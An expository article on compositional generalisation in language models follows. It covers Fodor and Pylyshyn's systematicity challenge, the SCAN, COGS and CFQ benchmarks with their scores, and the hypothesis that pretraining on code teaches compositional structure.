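# Compositional generalisation in language models and the hypothesis that code teaches compositional structure

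## What compositional generalisation means

Compositional generalisation is the ability to understand or produce new combinations of familiar parts. People rely on it whenever they follow a sentence they have never heard before. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether artificial neural networks can have it. The question now also matters in practice, because developers choose what their language models learn from. Most include a lot of program code, and according to the code hypothesis, models learn compositional patterns from this code and apply them to natural language as well.

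In SCAN, a test for neural networks, a learner has to turn commands into actions. A learner might know that "walk" means WALK, "walk twice" means WALK WALK, and "jump" means JUMP, and then receive "jump twice" for the first time. "Walk" and "jump" are *primitives*, the smallest reusable parts of the task. "Twice" introduces a *rule*, which is to perform the preceding verb's action two times. "Jump twice" is a *new combination* because the learner has met "jump" and the rule separately but never together. It will answer JUMP JUMP if it has learned the rule independently of walking, but it will have no basis for an answer if it has stored "walk twice" as a single unit.

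One example of "twice" is weak evidence of its meaning, since the word might mean "and then walk". In *From Frege to chatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) use a similar example with invented verbs and concede that a learner would probably need more than three examples to infer the structure. Real tests therefore show the learner a rule applied to several verbs before testing it on a verb it hasn't seen with that rule. Assuming the training includes enough examples to infer the rules, a learner generalises compositionally when it handles new combinations of parts and rules that each appeared in its training, but never together in that way.

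### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

"Jump twice" has a right answer only because the language of commands obeys the principle of compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004, revised 2025) gives the usual statement, that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. Structure matters because the same words can be combined in different ways. In "big dogs and cats", "big" may apply to the dogs alone or to both animals. Philosophers often call this Frege's principle, although the logician Gottlob Frege never formulated it. His former student Rudolf Carnap was the first to do so, according to Russin and colleagues.

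The principle is about languages, and a speaker of a compositional language need not process it compositionally. Russin and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a language has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred possible sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. The two behave identically on those hundred sentences. A test that distinguishes them is to teach each speaker one sentence containing a new name, then try that name with the other nine predicates. Only the speaker who knows the rule will understand the new sentences. Machine-learning tests of compositional generalisation work in much the same way.

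Natural languages are less regular than Evans's. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help much in understanding the idiom "the man kicked the bucket", and defenders of the principle accept idioms as exceptions. They need to claim only that most words contribute roughly the same meaning wherever they occur.

Compositional generalisation includes systematicity and productivity. *Systematicity* is the ability to handle new pairings of known parts. For example, someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally understand "the dog is awake" too. *Productivity* is the ability to handle longer or deeper combinations. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a sentence that grows from "It's raining" to "She knows that it's raining" to "He believes that she knows that it's raining",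 with no obvious limit.

People have limits in both respects. Someone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" may not understand "within a watch", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. And hardly anyone can parse "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", though it is grammatical. Networks can also be good at one ability and bad at the other. In a 2018 experiment by Loula, Baroni and Lake, described in the encyclopedia's entry on connectionism, networks correctly interpreted "jump around right", which was not in their training data, but did very badly on commands longer than the ones they had trained on.

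### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple units whose connections change with learning. They relied little on productivity, since an opponent could deny that finite minds have unbounded abilities. They argued mainly from systematicity, which led to the same conclusion from a weaker premise.

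1. Human abilities come in linked families. No native speaker can say in English that John loves the girl and yet not know how to say that the girl loves John.
2. The link is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If the mind builds its representations from reusable constituents, and operates on them according to their structure, the link follows. The two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.
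4. A connectionist network has no such constituents built in. A network might have both abilities, or might equally well have one and lack the other.
5. A theory that permits either outcome does not explain why only one of them occurs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind, at the level of thought, is not a connectionist network. A network might still implement a symbolic system, much as a circuit board runs a program, but the explanation of thought would then lie in the symbols. They compared the connectionist picture to learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where one can learn any part without learning the rest. They called minds with such isolated abilities and gaps between them "punctate", and thought none existed.

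Connectionists answered in several ways. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, denied that connectionists did without structured representations and pointed to numerous attempts to build them. Paul Smolensky proposed representing each role in a sentence (subject, object) by one vector and whatever fills the role by another, then binding the pair by multiplying them together. The representations of John as lover and John as beloved then both contain the vector for "John". David Chalmers objected that the argument proves too much, because if the basic features of networks rule out systematicity, they also rule it out in a network that implements a symbolic system, and presumably in the brain.

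Other critics objected that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, since one can write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, accept this but reply that such a program needs an extra rule to block the second sentence, whereas a symbolic system without that rule is systematic by default. That seems right, but being systematic by default is a good deal weaker than being guaranteed to be systematic.

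*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that neural networks can behave compositionally, as Smolensky's work proved, but that it is not straightforward for them to do so. A network with no built-in symbols may or may not turn out systematic, so the difference must lie largely in its training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that architecture alone will not solve the problem, and that the interesting question is what further sources of information a learner needs.

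Goodale and Mascarenhas would say that this changes the subject. If some minds had a language of only four sentences (*a* loves *a*, *a* loves *b*, *b* loves *a*, *b* loves *b*), a list of those sentences would reproduce their behaviour perfectly but would not explain why all these minds have all four rather than, say, three. On this view, even flawless behaviour would not answer the 1988 challenge, which was to explain systematicity. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise reads Fodor and Pylyshyn as defining compositionality as a property of mental representations. This is an accurate account of the original challenge, but experiments on training data mostly measure what models do, and their results hold whichever side is right about the mind.

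### How training shapes a language model

A neural sequence model reads a string of *tokens* (words, parts of words or symbols) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its *weights* are the numbers that determine how it transforms input into output. Training compares the model's prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. To write text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the string and repeats.

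Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, a design from 2017. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In an *attention* layer every position produces a query (what information it needs), a key (what it has to offer) and a value (the content it will pass on). With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, and with *d* the length of a key vector, the output is

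$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product *QK*ᵀ scores how well each query matches each key, and the softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to one. Each position then receives a weighted average of the values. In "jump twice", the query at "twice" might match the key at "jump", so that the position of "twice" receives the identity of the verb. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are learned, so training determines which queries match which keys. After attention has moved information between positions, a *feed-forward* layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

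Training usually proceeds in stages. *Pretraining* is next-token prediction on a huge body of text, now routinely trillions of tokens, and includes most of the code the model is trained on. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some task or style. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces whole answers, a scoring procedure rates them (using human preferences, for example, or by checking the final result), and the update makes highly rated answers more likely. With *in-context learning*, the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights.

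In-context learning makes it harder to define a new combination. A researcher can leave "jump twice" out of the prompt, but can hardly guarantee that it was missing from trillions of tokens of pretraining text. Russin and colleagues see a possible benefit in this pretraining. The text may contain so many passages where the next word depends on combining newly introduced elements that the model learns a procedure for combining them. A problem that is new relative to the prompt would then still be of a type that was common in pretraining.

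Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested a deliberate version of this idea in 2023. They trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature languages, in which invented words stood for coloured discs or operations on them, such as "repeat three times". For each item, the network was given some example phrases and had to work out the meaning of a new one. It did so well on held-out languages that they declared the 1988 challenge met.

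Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the same trained network on different questions. Of 100 phrases in the kind of language Lake and Baroni had used for evaluation, the network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under some assignments and 25 under none. All the operations in training had produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, nor to repeat it once, which amounts to leaving it alone. When they retrained it without operations that produce four discs, it could not reliably learn those either. They did not test people on the new items, so the comparison with people rests on their strong suspicion that people would cope. A small network trained on one artificial task is also poor evidence about models trained on much of the internet. Still, the training clearly produced systematic behaviour across part of the range its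 data covered, and very little beyond.

Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, take a more favourable view of large models. These models can combine concepts that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Even in GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 67% of generated sentences had a syntactic structure found in no training sentence. Griffiths and colleagues grant that misspellings or odd capitalisation can still change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and that a gap between models and humans remains. They also observe that these abilities arise in networks trained on data generated by symbolic systems. Program code is an especially pure example of such data.

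### Memory, long reasoning and ordinary test scores

A model can answer correctly without compositional generalisation, most obviously from memory. If its training text contained "jump twice" with its translation, it can reproduce that translation. The larger the training set, the harder it is to rule this out.

Ordinary test accuracy misleads in a subtler way. Machine learning researchers usually set aside a random sample of the examples for testing. The test items are then new as whole strings, but their parts have very probably appeared together in training. If "jump twice" is in the test set, for example, "jump twice and walk" may be in the training set. A compositional test removes a whole class of combinations from training, such as every command that joins "jump" to another word. Russin and colleagues review a series of studies in which standard networks excelled on random splits and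 did far worse on compositional ones. A high score on a random split is therefore no evidence about how well a network will do on a compositional one.

Multi-step reasoning is the easiest of these to confuse with composition, since a long solution is itself made of parts. "Jump twice" takes a single step, and the difficulty lies in combining "jump" with "twice". A school problem in which Tom buys four apples, gives away two and shares out the rest takes several steps, but in an order familiar from textbooks. A model can fail the apple problem because it loses count, whereas it can fail "jump twice" because it never learned the rule separately from the verb. The two abilities do interact, though. Russin and colleagues report that one model did poorly on a compositional test under a standard prompt and almost perfectly when the prompt led it through intermediate steps, so a compositional score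 may depend partly on how well a model reasons step by step.

Suppose a model trained on text and code beats one trained on text alone at mathematical word problems. The code may have taught it to recombine known parts. It may equally have taught it to keep track of intermediate values, exposed it to more arithmetic, or contained worked solutions much like the test items. Many studies of code report only benchmarks of this sort, and even a large gain on them cannot distinguish between these explanations. A test with held-out combinations can do better if the researchers also report the gain on familiar combinations. If scores rise together on both, code may simply have improved the model overall.

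## How compositional generalisation is tested and how models score

Most tests of compositional generalisation follow the same recipe. Researchers write a small grammar that generates inputs along with their correct outputs, and hold back a whole class of combinations for testing. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, write the conditions in set notation, with *P* for the primitives, *R* for the rules and *C* for the combinations:

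$$P_{\text{test}}\subseteq P_{\text{train}},\qquad R_{\text{test}}\subseteq R_{\text{train}},\qquad C_{\text{train}}\cap C_{\text{test}}=\emptyset$$

The test set contains only primitives and rules that occur in training, but combines them in ways that do not. The usual measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of test items on which every token of the output is correct. An output with one misplaced bracket therefore scores the same as one that is entirely wrong. Exact matching rules out lenient marking, but it also makes scores depend on the length and notation of the outputs.

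### SCAN: a new verb and longer commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN from 13 words and six actions. Its grammar generates 20,910 commands, each with one correct action sequence. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times.

"Generalization without Systematicity" trained 180 configurations of recurrent network, a design that reads one word at a time and was standard before transformers. When the commands were split at random into training and test sets, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. The paper then tried harder splits.

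In the *add-jump* split, the training data contains "jump" only on its own, while the other verbs appear in every kind of command. The test consists of all the longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". The best network scored 1.2%. The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%, probably because the action LTURN also occurs in the output of commands like "walk left". The training data therefore showed LTURN in many contexts, but JUMP only alone. Lake and Baroni concede that a network may lack any evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added a few longer "jump" commands to the training data. With eight of them the network got 38.3% of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. It could learn to combine "jump" with other words, but it needed many examples, whereas a learner that had the rule for "twice" would need very few.

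The *length* split trains models on every command that takes up to 22 actions and tests them on commands that take 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%. It rose to 60.2% when the researchers forced the network to produce an output of the right length, so ending the output at the right point was much of the difficulty.

Even networks that scored well made strange errors. One that scored about 90% on "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A high score on SCAN therefore does not guarantee that a network has learned the rules, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that the dataset does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Specialised architectures have since come close to perfect scores, but an ordinary small transformer still has trouble. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*,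 rewrote the commands as templates with slots for the changeable words, which gives the model some of the structure it would otherwise have to learn, and reached only 47.8% on add-jump.

### COGS: new words in old structures, and new structures

SCAN covers a tiny corner of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, wanted something closer to real language, and chose semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning (its *logical form*). For the test sentence "The cake on the table burned", the logical form has four parts:

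| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `* cake(x_1)` | "the cake", which is word 1 |
| `* table(x_4)` | "the table", which is word 4 |
| `cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)` | the cake is on the table |
| `burn.theme(x_5, x_1)` | the cake is the thing that burned |

Each number is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from zero, and an asterisk stands for "the".

COGS has 24,155 training examples and 21 types of test case with 1,000 items each. Eighteen types require *lexical generalisation*, which means handling a known word in a grammatical position where it never appeared in training. Nine of these put a word into a new role. For example, "hedgehog" might appear in training only as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the model must then parse "The baby liked the hedgehog". Another six move a verb from one construction to another, such as from active to passive. The last three pair a noun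 with a verb that gives it an unfamiliar semantic role. For example, "cobra" might be the subject of "helped" in training and of "froze" in the test.

The remaining three types require *structural generalisation*, using a known phrase structure in a new position or nested more deeply. "The cake on the table burned" is an example of the first type, because in training a phrase like "on the table" only modifies an object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The other two types are deeper chains of clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that...") and of prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor"). For both, training sentences go up to depth 2, and test sentences cover depths 3 to 12.

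In lexical cases the model has already seen a sentence with the right structure, and *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the task as learning to fill fixed templates. In structural cases there is no template to fill. In Kim and Linzen's early experiments, networks trained only on COGS scored 96% to 99% on an ordinary test set. On the generalisation set, the transformer averaged 35% and two kinds of recurrent network averaged 32% and 16%. All three scored zero or almost zero on every structural type.

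The networks also failed at three to five levels of this kind of nesting, which people can follow. Depth 12 alone might seem an unfair test, since people struggle with such sentences too.

Because all the types have the same number of items, a model that gets every lexical item right and every structural item wrong scores 18/21, or 85.7%. A COGS score below that is therefore compatible with no structural generalisation, and a rise from 60% to 80% may be entirely lexical. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) collects results from earlier papers. In one of them, T5, a pretrained transformer, scored 83% overall, with a lexical average of 97% and structural scores of 0%, 0% and 9%. Another model scored 88% overall, with 25% and 35% on the two kinds of deeper nesting, though its developers had tuned it on data drawn from the generalisation set. The overall scores differ by only five points,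 although the second model sometimes handles deeper nesting and T5 hardly ever does.

Some specialised parsers handle the deeper nesting. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) reports that every earlier method that handled it well used tree structures, and presents one that does so without them.

### How the notation changes the score

A researcher can write the same meaning in many notations, and a model may find one much easier than another. COGS-vf (for "variable-free") has the same sentences as COGS but simpler outputs. For "A dog chased Emma", the original notation gives

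```
dog(x_1) AND chase.agent(x_2, x_1) AND chase.theme(x_2, Emma)
```

and the variable-free one gives

```
chase(agent = dog, theme = Emma)
```

*Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) tested both notations with models of various sizes, and the original notation gave worse scores in every case.

Wu and colleagues object that the short form loses some of the meaning. It renders "A zebra needs to walk" as `need(agent = zebra, xcomp = walk(agent = zebra))`, which could equally mean that one zebra needs another to walk. The original form uses one variable for both roles, which shows that the same zebra fills both. Part of the gain on COGS-vf therefore comes from dropping a difficult part of the task, which is marking when two roles refer to the same individual.

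Wu and colleagues also show, however, that the original notation is hard for reasons unrelated to meaning. Each variable consists of three tokens, `x`, `_` and a number, and the first two carry no information. Deleting only those two raised a small transformer's accuracy on one lexical type (a name first seen alone, then as an object) from 62.4% to 81.1%, but hardly improved the structural types. Those are affected by the numbers, which record word positions. Longer sentences need numbers that the model has rarely or never had to write, and exact matching accepts only those numbers, even though any consistent set would mean the same. When Wu and colleagues changed the format and combined several examples into longer training items, even simple models began to succeed on structural cases.

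Kim and Linzen had anticipated this explanation and had evidence against it. Only 0.5% of their networks' errors on deeper nesting had the right structure but wrong numbers, while in 90.3% the network stopped too early. But a network that can't write the next number may well stop instead, so counting errors gives weaker evidence than rerunning the test with different notation, as Wu and colleagues did.

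ReCOGS, a revised version of COGS, removes the redundant tokens and gives variables arbitrary numbers, so that "Mia ate a cake" becomes `Mia(3); cake(21); eat(6) AND agent(6,3) AND theme(6,21)`. It is easier than COGS in some ways, but harder in others because the model can no longer copy word positions. Small models trained from scratch still struggled with it. The 2020 failures on COGS were therefore only partly due to notation.

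Notation matters especially for the code hypothesis, because the logical forms in COGS look much like lines of code. Training on code might therefore raise a model's score by giving it practice with brackets and arguments, without making it better at combining meanings.

### Sentences and strings as outputs

In English Passivization, the model turns active sentences into passive ones, such as "Your quails amused some vulture" into "Some vulture was amused by your quails". Both the input and the output are ordinary sentences, so familiarity with formal notation doesn't help. The correct rule moves the object to the front, but a simpler rule that moves the second noun also fits this example. The two rules give different results when the subject contains two nouns. For "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail", *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) gives the right answer as "Her quail was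 annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns". A model using the simpler rule would produce "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses".

This resembles the structural case in COGS where a modified phrase moves to subject position. But the scoring can be more forgiving. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) checks only whether the object has moved to the front, so a model can pass despite mistakes elsewhere in the sentence.

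PCFG SET, from *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), does without natural language. Its inputs are nested operations on strings of letters. "Repeat A B" gives A B A B, for example, and "reverse repeat A B" gives B A B A. Instead of one overall score it has five separate tests. Two measure systematicity and productivity, and the other three concern how a model arrives at its answers as well as whether it gets them right:

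- *Substitutivity*: does the model's answer stay the same when a synonym replaces an operation's name?
- *Localism*: does it treat a part of the input in the same way inside a larger expression as it does alone?
- *Overgeneralisation*: when a few training examples break a rule, does it apply the rule to them anyway?

Keeping the five scores apart avoids the averaging problem in COGS.

### CFQ: measuring how new the combinations are

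In SCAN and COGS, a researcher decides by hand which combinations to hold out. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) replaced that decision with a measurement. Its dataset, CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The model has to translate each question into SPARQL, a database query language.

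Keysers and colleagues generated each question by applying rules from a set of 443, compared with 38 for SCAN. They call individual rules *atoms* and combinations of rules *compounds*. Roughly, "directed" and "Who [did something to] [something]?" are atoms, and "Who directed [something]?" is a compound. In a good test of composition, each atom is about as common in the test set as in the training set, while the frequencies of compounds differ as much as possible.

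To measure this they used the Chernoff coefficient. If item *k* makes up a share $p_k$ of the training set and $q_k$ of the test set, then

$$C_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k p_k^{\,\alpha}\,q_k^{\,1-\alpha}$$

The coefficient is 1 when the two sets have the same distribution and 0 when they have nothing in common. Divergence is one minus the coefficient, with α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds:

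$$D_{\text{atom}}=1-C_{0.5},\qquad D_{\text{compound}}=1-C_{0.1}$$

Suppose a toy language has two verbs and two modifiers, and so four compounds.

| Compound | Share of training (*p*) | Share of test (*q*) | *p*^0.1 × *q*^0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk twice | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.117 |
| jump thrice | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.117 |
| walk thrice | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| jump twice | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each of the four words is equally common in both sets, so atom divergence is 0. The last column adds up to 0.235, and compound divergence is 0.765. Now let "walk thrice" and "jump twice" each make up 5% of training, at the expense of the other two. The sum rises to 0.882 and compound divergence drops to 0.118. With α at 0.1, a compound counts as largely familiar if it occurs in training at all, even rarely, which is what Keysers and colleagues intended. (The real calculation also includes larger compounds, with weights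 to avoid counting the same material twice.)

A search program then looks for a split that maximises compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Keysers and colleagues made three of these *maximum compound divergence* (MCD) splits, all with compound divergence of about 0.7. Three networks that scored 97% to 99% on a random split of CFQ averaged between 15% and 19% on the MCD splits. Splitting SCAN the same way lowered scores from nearly 100% to between 1% and 6%. Across many splits of CFQ, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, and divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy. The difference in length between training and test items, a known difficulty for such networks, explained 11% to 22%.

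Kim and Linzen point out that a split found by a search program need not match any distinction a linguist would recognise, and that it can leave some test compounds in training. In the table above, for example, "walk twice" and "jump thrice" appear in training and also make up a fifth of the test set. In COGS, a held-out combination never occurs in training. This makes a COGS failure easier to interpret, but CFQ covers many more kinds of combination and gives a numerical estimate of how hard the test should be.

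### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in 2026

The early scores come from small networks trained from scratch on each task. Qiu and colleagues tested pretrained models of different sizes on these tests. With fine-tuning, larger models mostly did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. With in-context learning, accuracy rose with size, but even a 540-billion-parameter model usually scored below much smaller fine-tuned models.

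Fu and Liu asked whether the training method was at fault. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for each correct token, but composition requires the whole output to be right. They compared this method with reinforcement learning on complete outputs. After some initial fine-tuning, the model writes eight answers to each input. In the *binary* version, an answer scores 1 if it matches the correct output exactly and 0 otherwise. The *composite* version also gives partial credit for the right primitives and the right pattern. Training then makes answers that score above the average of the eight more likely and those below it less likely.

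The experiments used two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and four datasets. The fourth, GeoQuery, contains human-written questions about geography, such as "What states border Texas?". Its *template* split holds out whole output patterns. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Llama, fine-tuning | Llama, binary | Llama, composite | Qwen, fine-tuning | Qwen, binary | Qwen, composite |
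|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| SCAN, turn left | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4 | 52.5 | 52.1 | 73.7 | 75.3 | 77.9 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
| CFQ, mean of three MCD splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

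Reinforcement learning gives the best score in every row, though mostly by two or three points. The gain is largest on SCAN's length split, where Llama's accuracy doubles with the composite reward.

Reinforcement learning probably does not teach the models new combinations, however. Fu and Liu also let each model make ten attempts at every item and counted the item as correct if any attempt was right. On the SCAN length split, fine-tuned Llama then scored 23.8% and the two reinforcement-learning versions scored 23.8% and 24.4%. On the hardest CFQ split, all three scored between 83% and 84%. The fine-tuned model could already produce nearly as many right answers, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to give them on the first attempt. The fine-tuned model's wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery also contained more sequences that were common in training, which suggests that it was repeating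 familiar patterns.

Every score in the COGS row is below 85.7%, and Fu and Liu do not separate lexical from structural cases, so these models may not generalise structurally at all. It is also unclear which test items Fu and Liu used. They list 3,000, which is the size of COGS's ordinary test set, while its generalisation set has 21,000. But the scores look more like generalisation scores, since fine-tuned models usually get close to 100% on the ordinary set.

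Progress since the first experiments has been very uneven. Scores on CFQ's MCD splits have risen from under 20% to about 80%. On SCAN's length split, however, a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters scored 11.9%, below the 20.8% of Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network, which had a single layer of 50 units. That network was the best of 180 configurations, so the comparison favours it. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B are also small models from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

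### What the tests miss

Most of these datasets are artificial. COGS's grammar covers sentence types that make up 70% to 80% of sentences in ordinary English, but its sentences lack the ambiguity and irregularity of real ones. Kim and Linzen also left out exceptions to grammatical rules. English speakers accept "Jane shipped John the cake" but not "Emma donated the museum the book". COGS uses this construction only with verbs that allow it, so a model that applied it to every verb would not score lower.

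Pretraining raises a more serious difficulty. SCAN, COGS and CFQ are public, so a model may have memorised the answers. Even if it hasn't, the split no longer ensures that the test combinations are new to it. In COGS, "hedgehog" is meant to be a word that the model has never seen as an object, but a pretrained model has surely read many sentences in which somebody sees, feeds or picks up a hedgehog. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this *combination leakage*. Wu and colleagues avoided it by using no pretrained models, which is a sound choice for studying a test but doesn't help in studying large language models.

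Leakage makes successes harder to interpret, but failures like T5's on COGS remain informative. T5's pretraining data must have included many sentences with subjects like "the cake on the table", yet the model got none of the COGS items with such subjects right. It had never been trained to translate these sentences into COGS's notation, and its knowledge of English was not enough to do so.

Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) argue in *CompoST* that publishing the pretraining data solves only part of the problem, because the datasets are too large to check for much beyond exact matches. They therefore tested whether a model that has seen the parts of a question can answer the whole, rather than whether the question was entirely new to it. They took networks of facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and turned each network and all its connected pieces into questions paired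 with SPARQL queries. Given "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?", a model should be able to answer a question asking for someone who is both married to Robinson's child and a parent of Malia Obama.

The training examples included pieces with up to 75% of a network's connections in the easy version, 50% in the medium version and 25% in the hard version. The models' F1 score, which combines how much of the correct answer they gave with how much of their answer was correct, fell from 0.45 to 0.26 to 0.09. F1 never exceeded 0.57, even when the prompt contained all the necessary pieces. Pretraining could have helped the models but evidently did not help enough. But the questions also require exact database terms, so some of the errors may have little to do with composition.

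### Asking models to state the rules

Xu and colleagues propose dropping the train-test split. They show a model every example in a small dataset and ask it for a Python program that generates the outputs from the inputs. If the model has identified how the examples are built, it can write a short program; otherwise it must list the examples one by one or guess.

In their task the input is a string of four letters and the output a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter has two possible values and alone determines four of the sixteen cells, so there are sixteen examples in all. The researchers measure a program by the size of the lookup table it amounts to, counting one for each input letter and each output cell in every entry. An ideal program has eight entries, one for each value of each letter. Each entry links one letter to four cells, which makes a total of 40. A program that simply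 lists the sixteen examples has sixteen entries of 4 + 16 items, or 320. Every example that the program gets wrong adds another 20. With *L* for the total, kept between 40 and 320, the score is

$$100\times\frac{320-L}{320-40}$$

A program with a table of size 100 and two errors has *L* = 140 and scores about 64.

The results depended heavily on the layout. When each letter controlled one row of the grid, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.9. When each letter controlled four cells scattered at random, they averaged 0.7 and 10.0, and most other models scored zero. The underlying structure is equally simple in both layouts, but scattered cells are much harder to see in text than rows. Some models listed all the examples, while others wrote short programs that were mostly wrong. All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or early 2025.

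The method avoids leakage because it does not require the combinations to be new to the model, but it measures whether a model can write a rule as a program rather than whether it can apply the rule. In a follow-up, Xu and colleagues showed four models only eight of the sixteen examples and asked them for the missing outputs, as in an ordinary test. When each letter controlled a row, Qwen-Max got every answer right, although its programs had averaged only 46.7. When each letter controlled a column, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 53.3% of the answers right but scored zero for its programs. The two measures were not significantly correlated. Fluent speakers can likewise use rules of grammar that they could not write down, so a poor program is weak evidence that a model cannot generalise compositionally.

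Writing the program also takes some programming skill. Xu and colleagues tested this by describing the rules in English and asking four models to turn them into code. The models did so correctly at least 98% of the time, so they could write the program once they knew the rule. But practice with code might still make a model quicker to look for a short program in the first place. In a comparison between models trained on more and less code, this effect would be hard to distinguish from a better grasp of composition.

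## The argument that code teaches compositional structure

An early version of the code hypothesis came from an attempt to explain why OpenAI's models improved so much in 2022. In a blog post that December, *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) asked why the GPT-3.5 models could solve problems by writing out intermediate steps (*chain-of-thought* reasoning) when the original GPT-3 could not. The main changes OpenAI had made in between were to train the models on code and to fine-tune them to follow instructions.

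Fu and colleagues argued by elimination. An earlier model, text-davinci-001, had been through the fine-tuning and was still bad at chain-of-thought reasoning, which left code as the "number one suspect". PaLM, a Google model whose training data was 5% code, could also reason this way. The post originally reported that text-davinci-001 could not do chain-of-thought reasoning at all, but was later corrected to say that it did so much worse. The correction weakens the argument, because text-davinci-001 apparently had no code training, and its partial ability suggests that code is not strictly necessary. Fu and colleagues called their observations correlations, and *Code: green pastures for LLMs*, in the newsletter Interconnects, called them circumstantial.

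Fu and colleagues also suggested that code might help because writing a procedure resembles solving a problem step by step. Peter Liu, then at Google Brain, pointed out that the next word in ordinary text usually depends on nearby words, whereas code often depends on something distant, such as an open bracket or the definition of a function. Fu and colleagues added that code might teach models to represent hierarchies. Most of this concerns multi-step reasoning, and only the points about distant dependencies and hierarchies come close to composition.

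In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen hypothesised that code helps because it is compositional, with a finite set of primitives, such as variable and function names, that are "broadly combined". Earlier studies had improved compositional generalisation by training models on artificial formal languages, and code has similarly strict syntax. In Petty and colleagues' experiments, more code in pretraining raised scores when the outputs were logical forms but lowered them on English Passivization. Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Code Is Equal*, write only that the control flow and compositional structure of code "may shape" how models learn multi-step reasoning.

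### What a short program contains

This Python program carries out commands like those in SCAN. Python ignores the text after each `#`, which shows the result for human readers.

```python
def twice(action):
    steps = action + action
    return steps

walk = ["WALK"]
jump = ["JUMP"]

twice(walk)                # WALK WALK
twice(jump)                # JUMP JUMP
twice(jump + twice(walk))  # JUMP WALK WALK JUMP WALK WALK
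```

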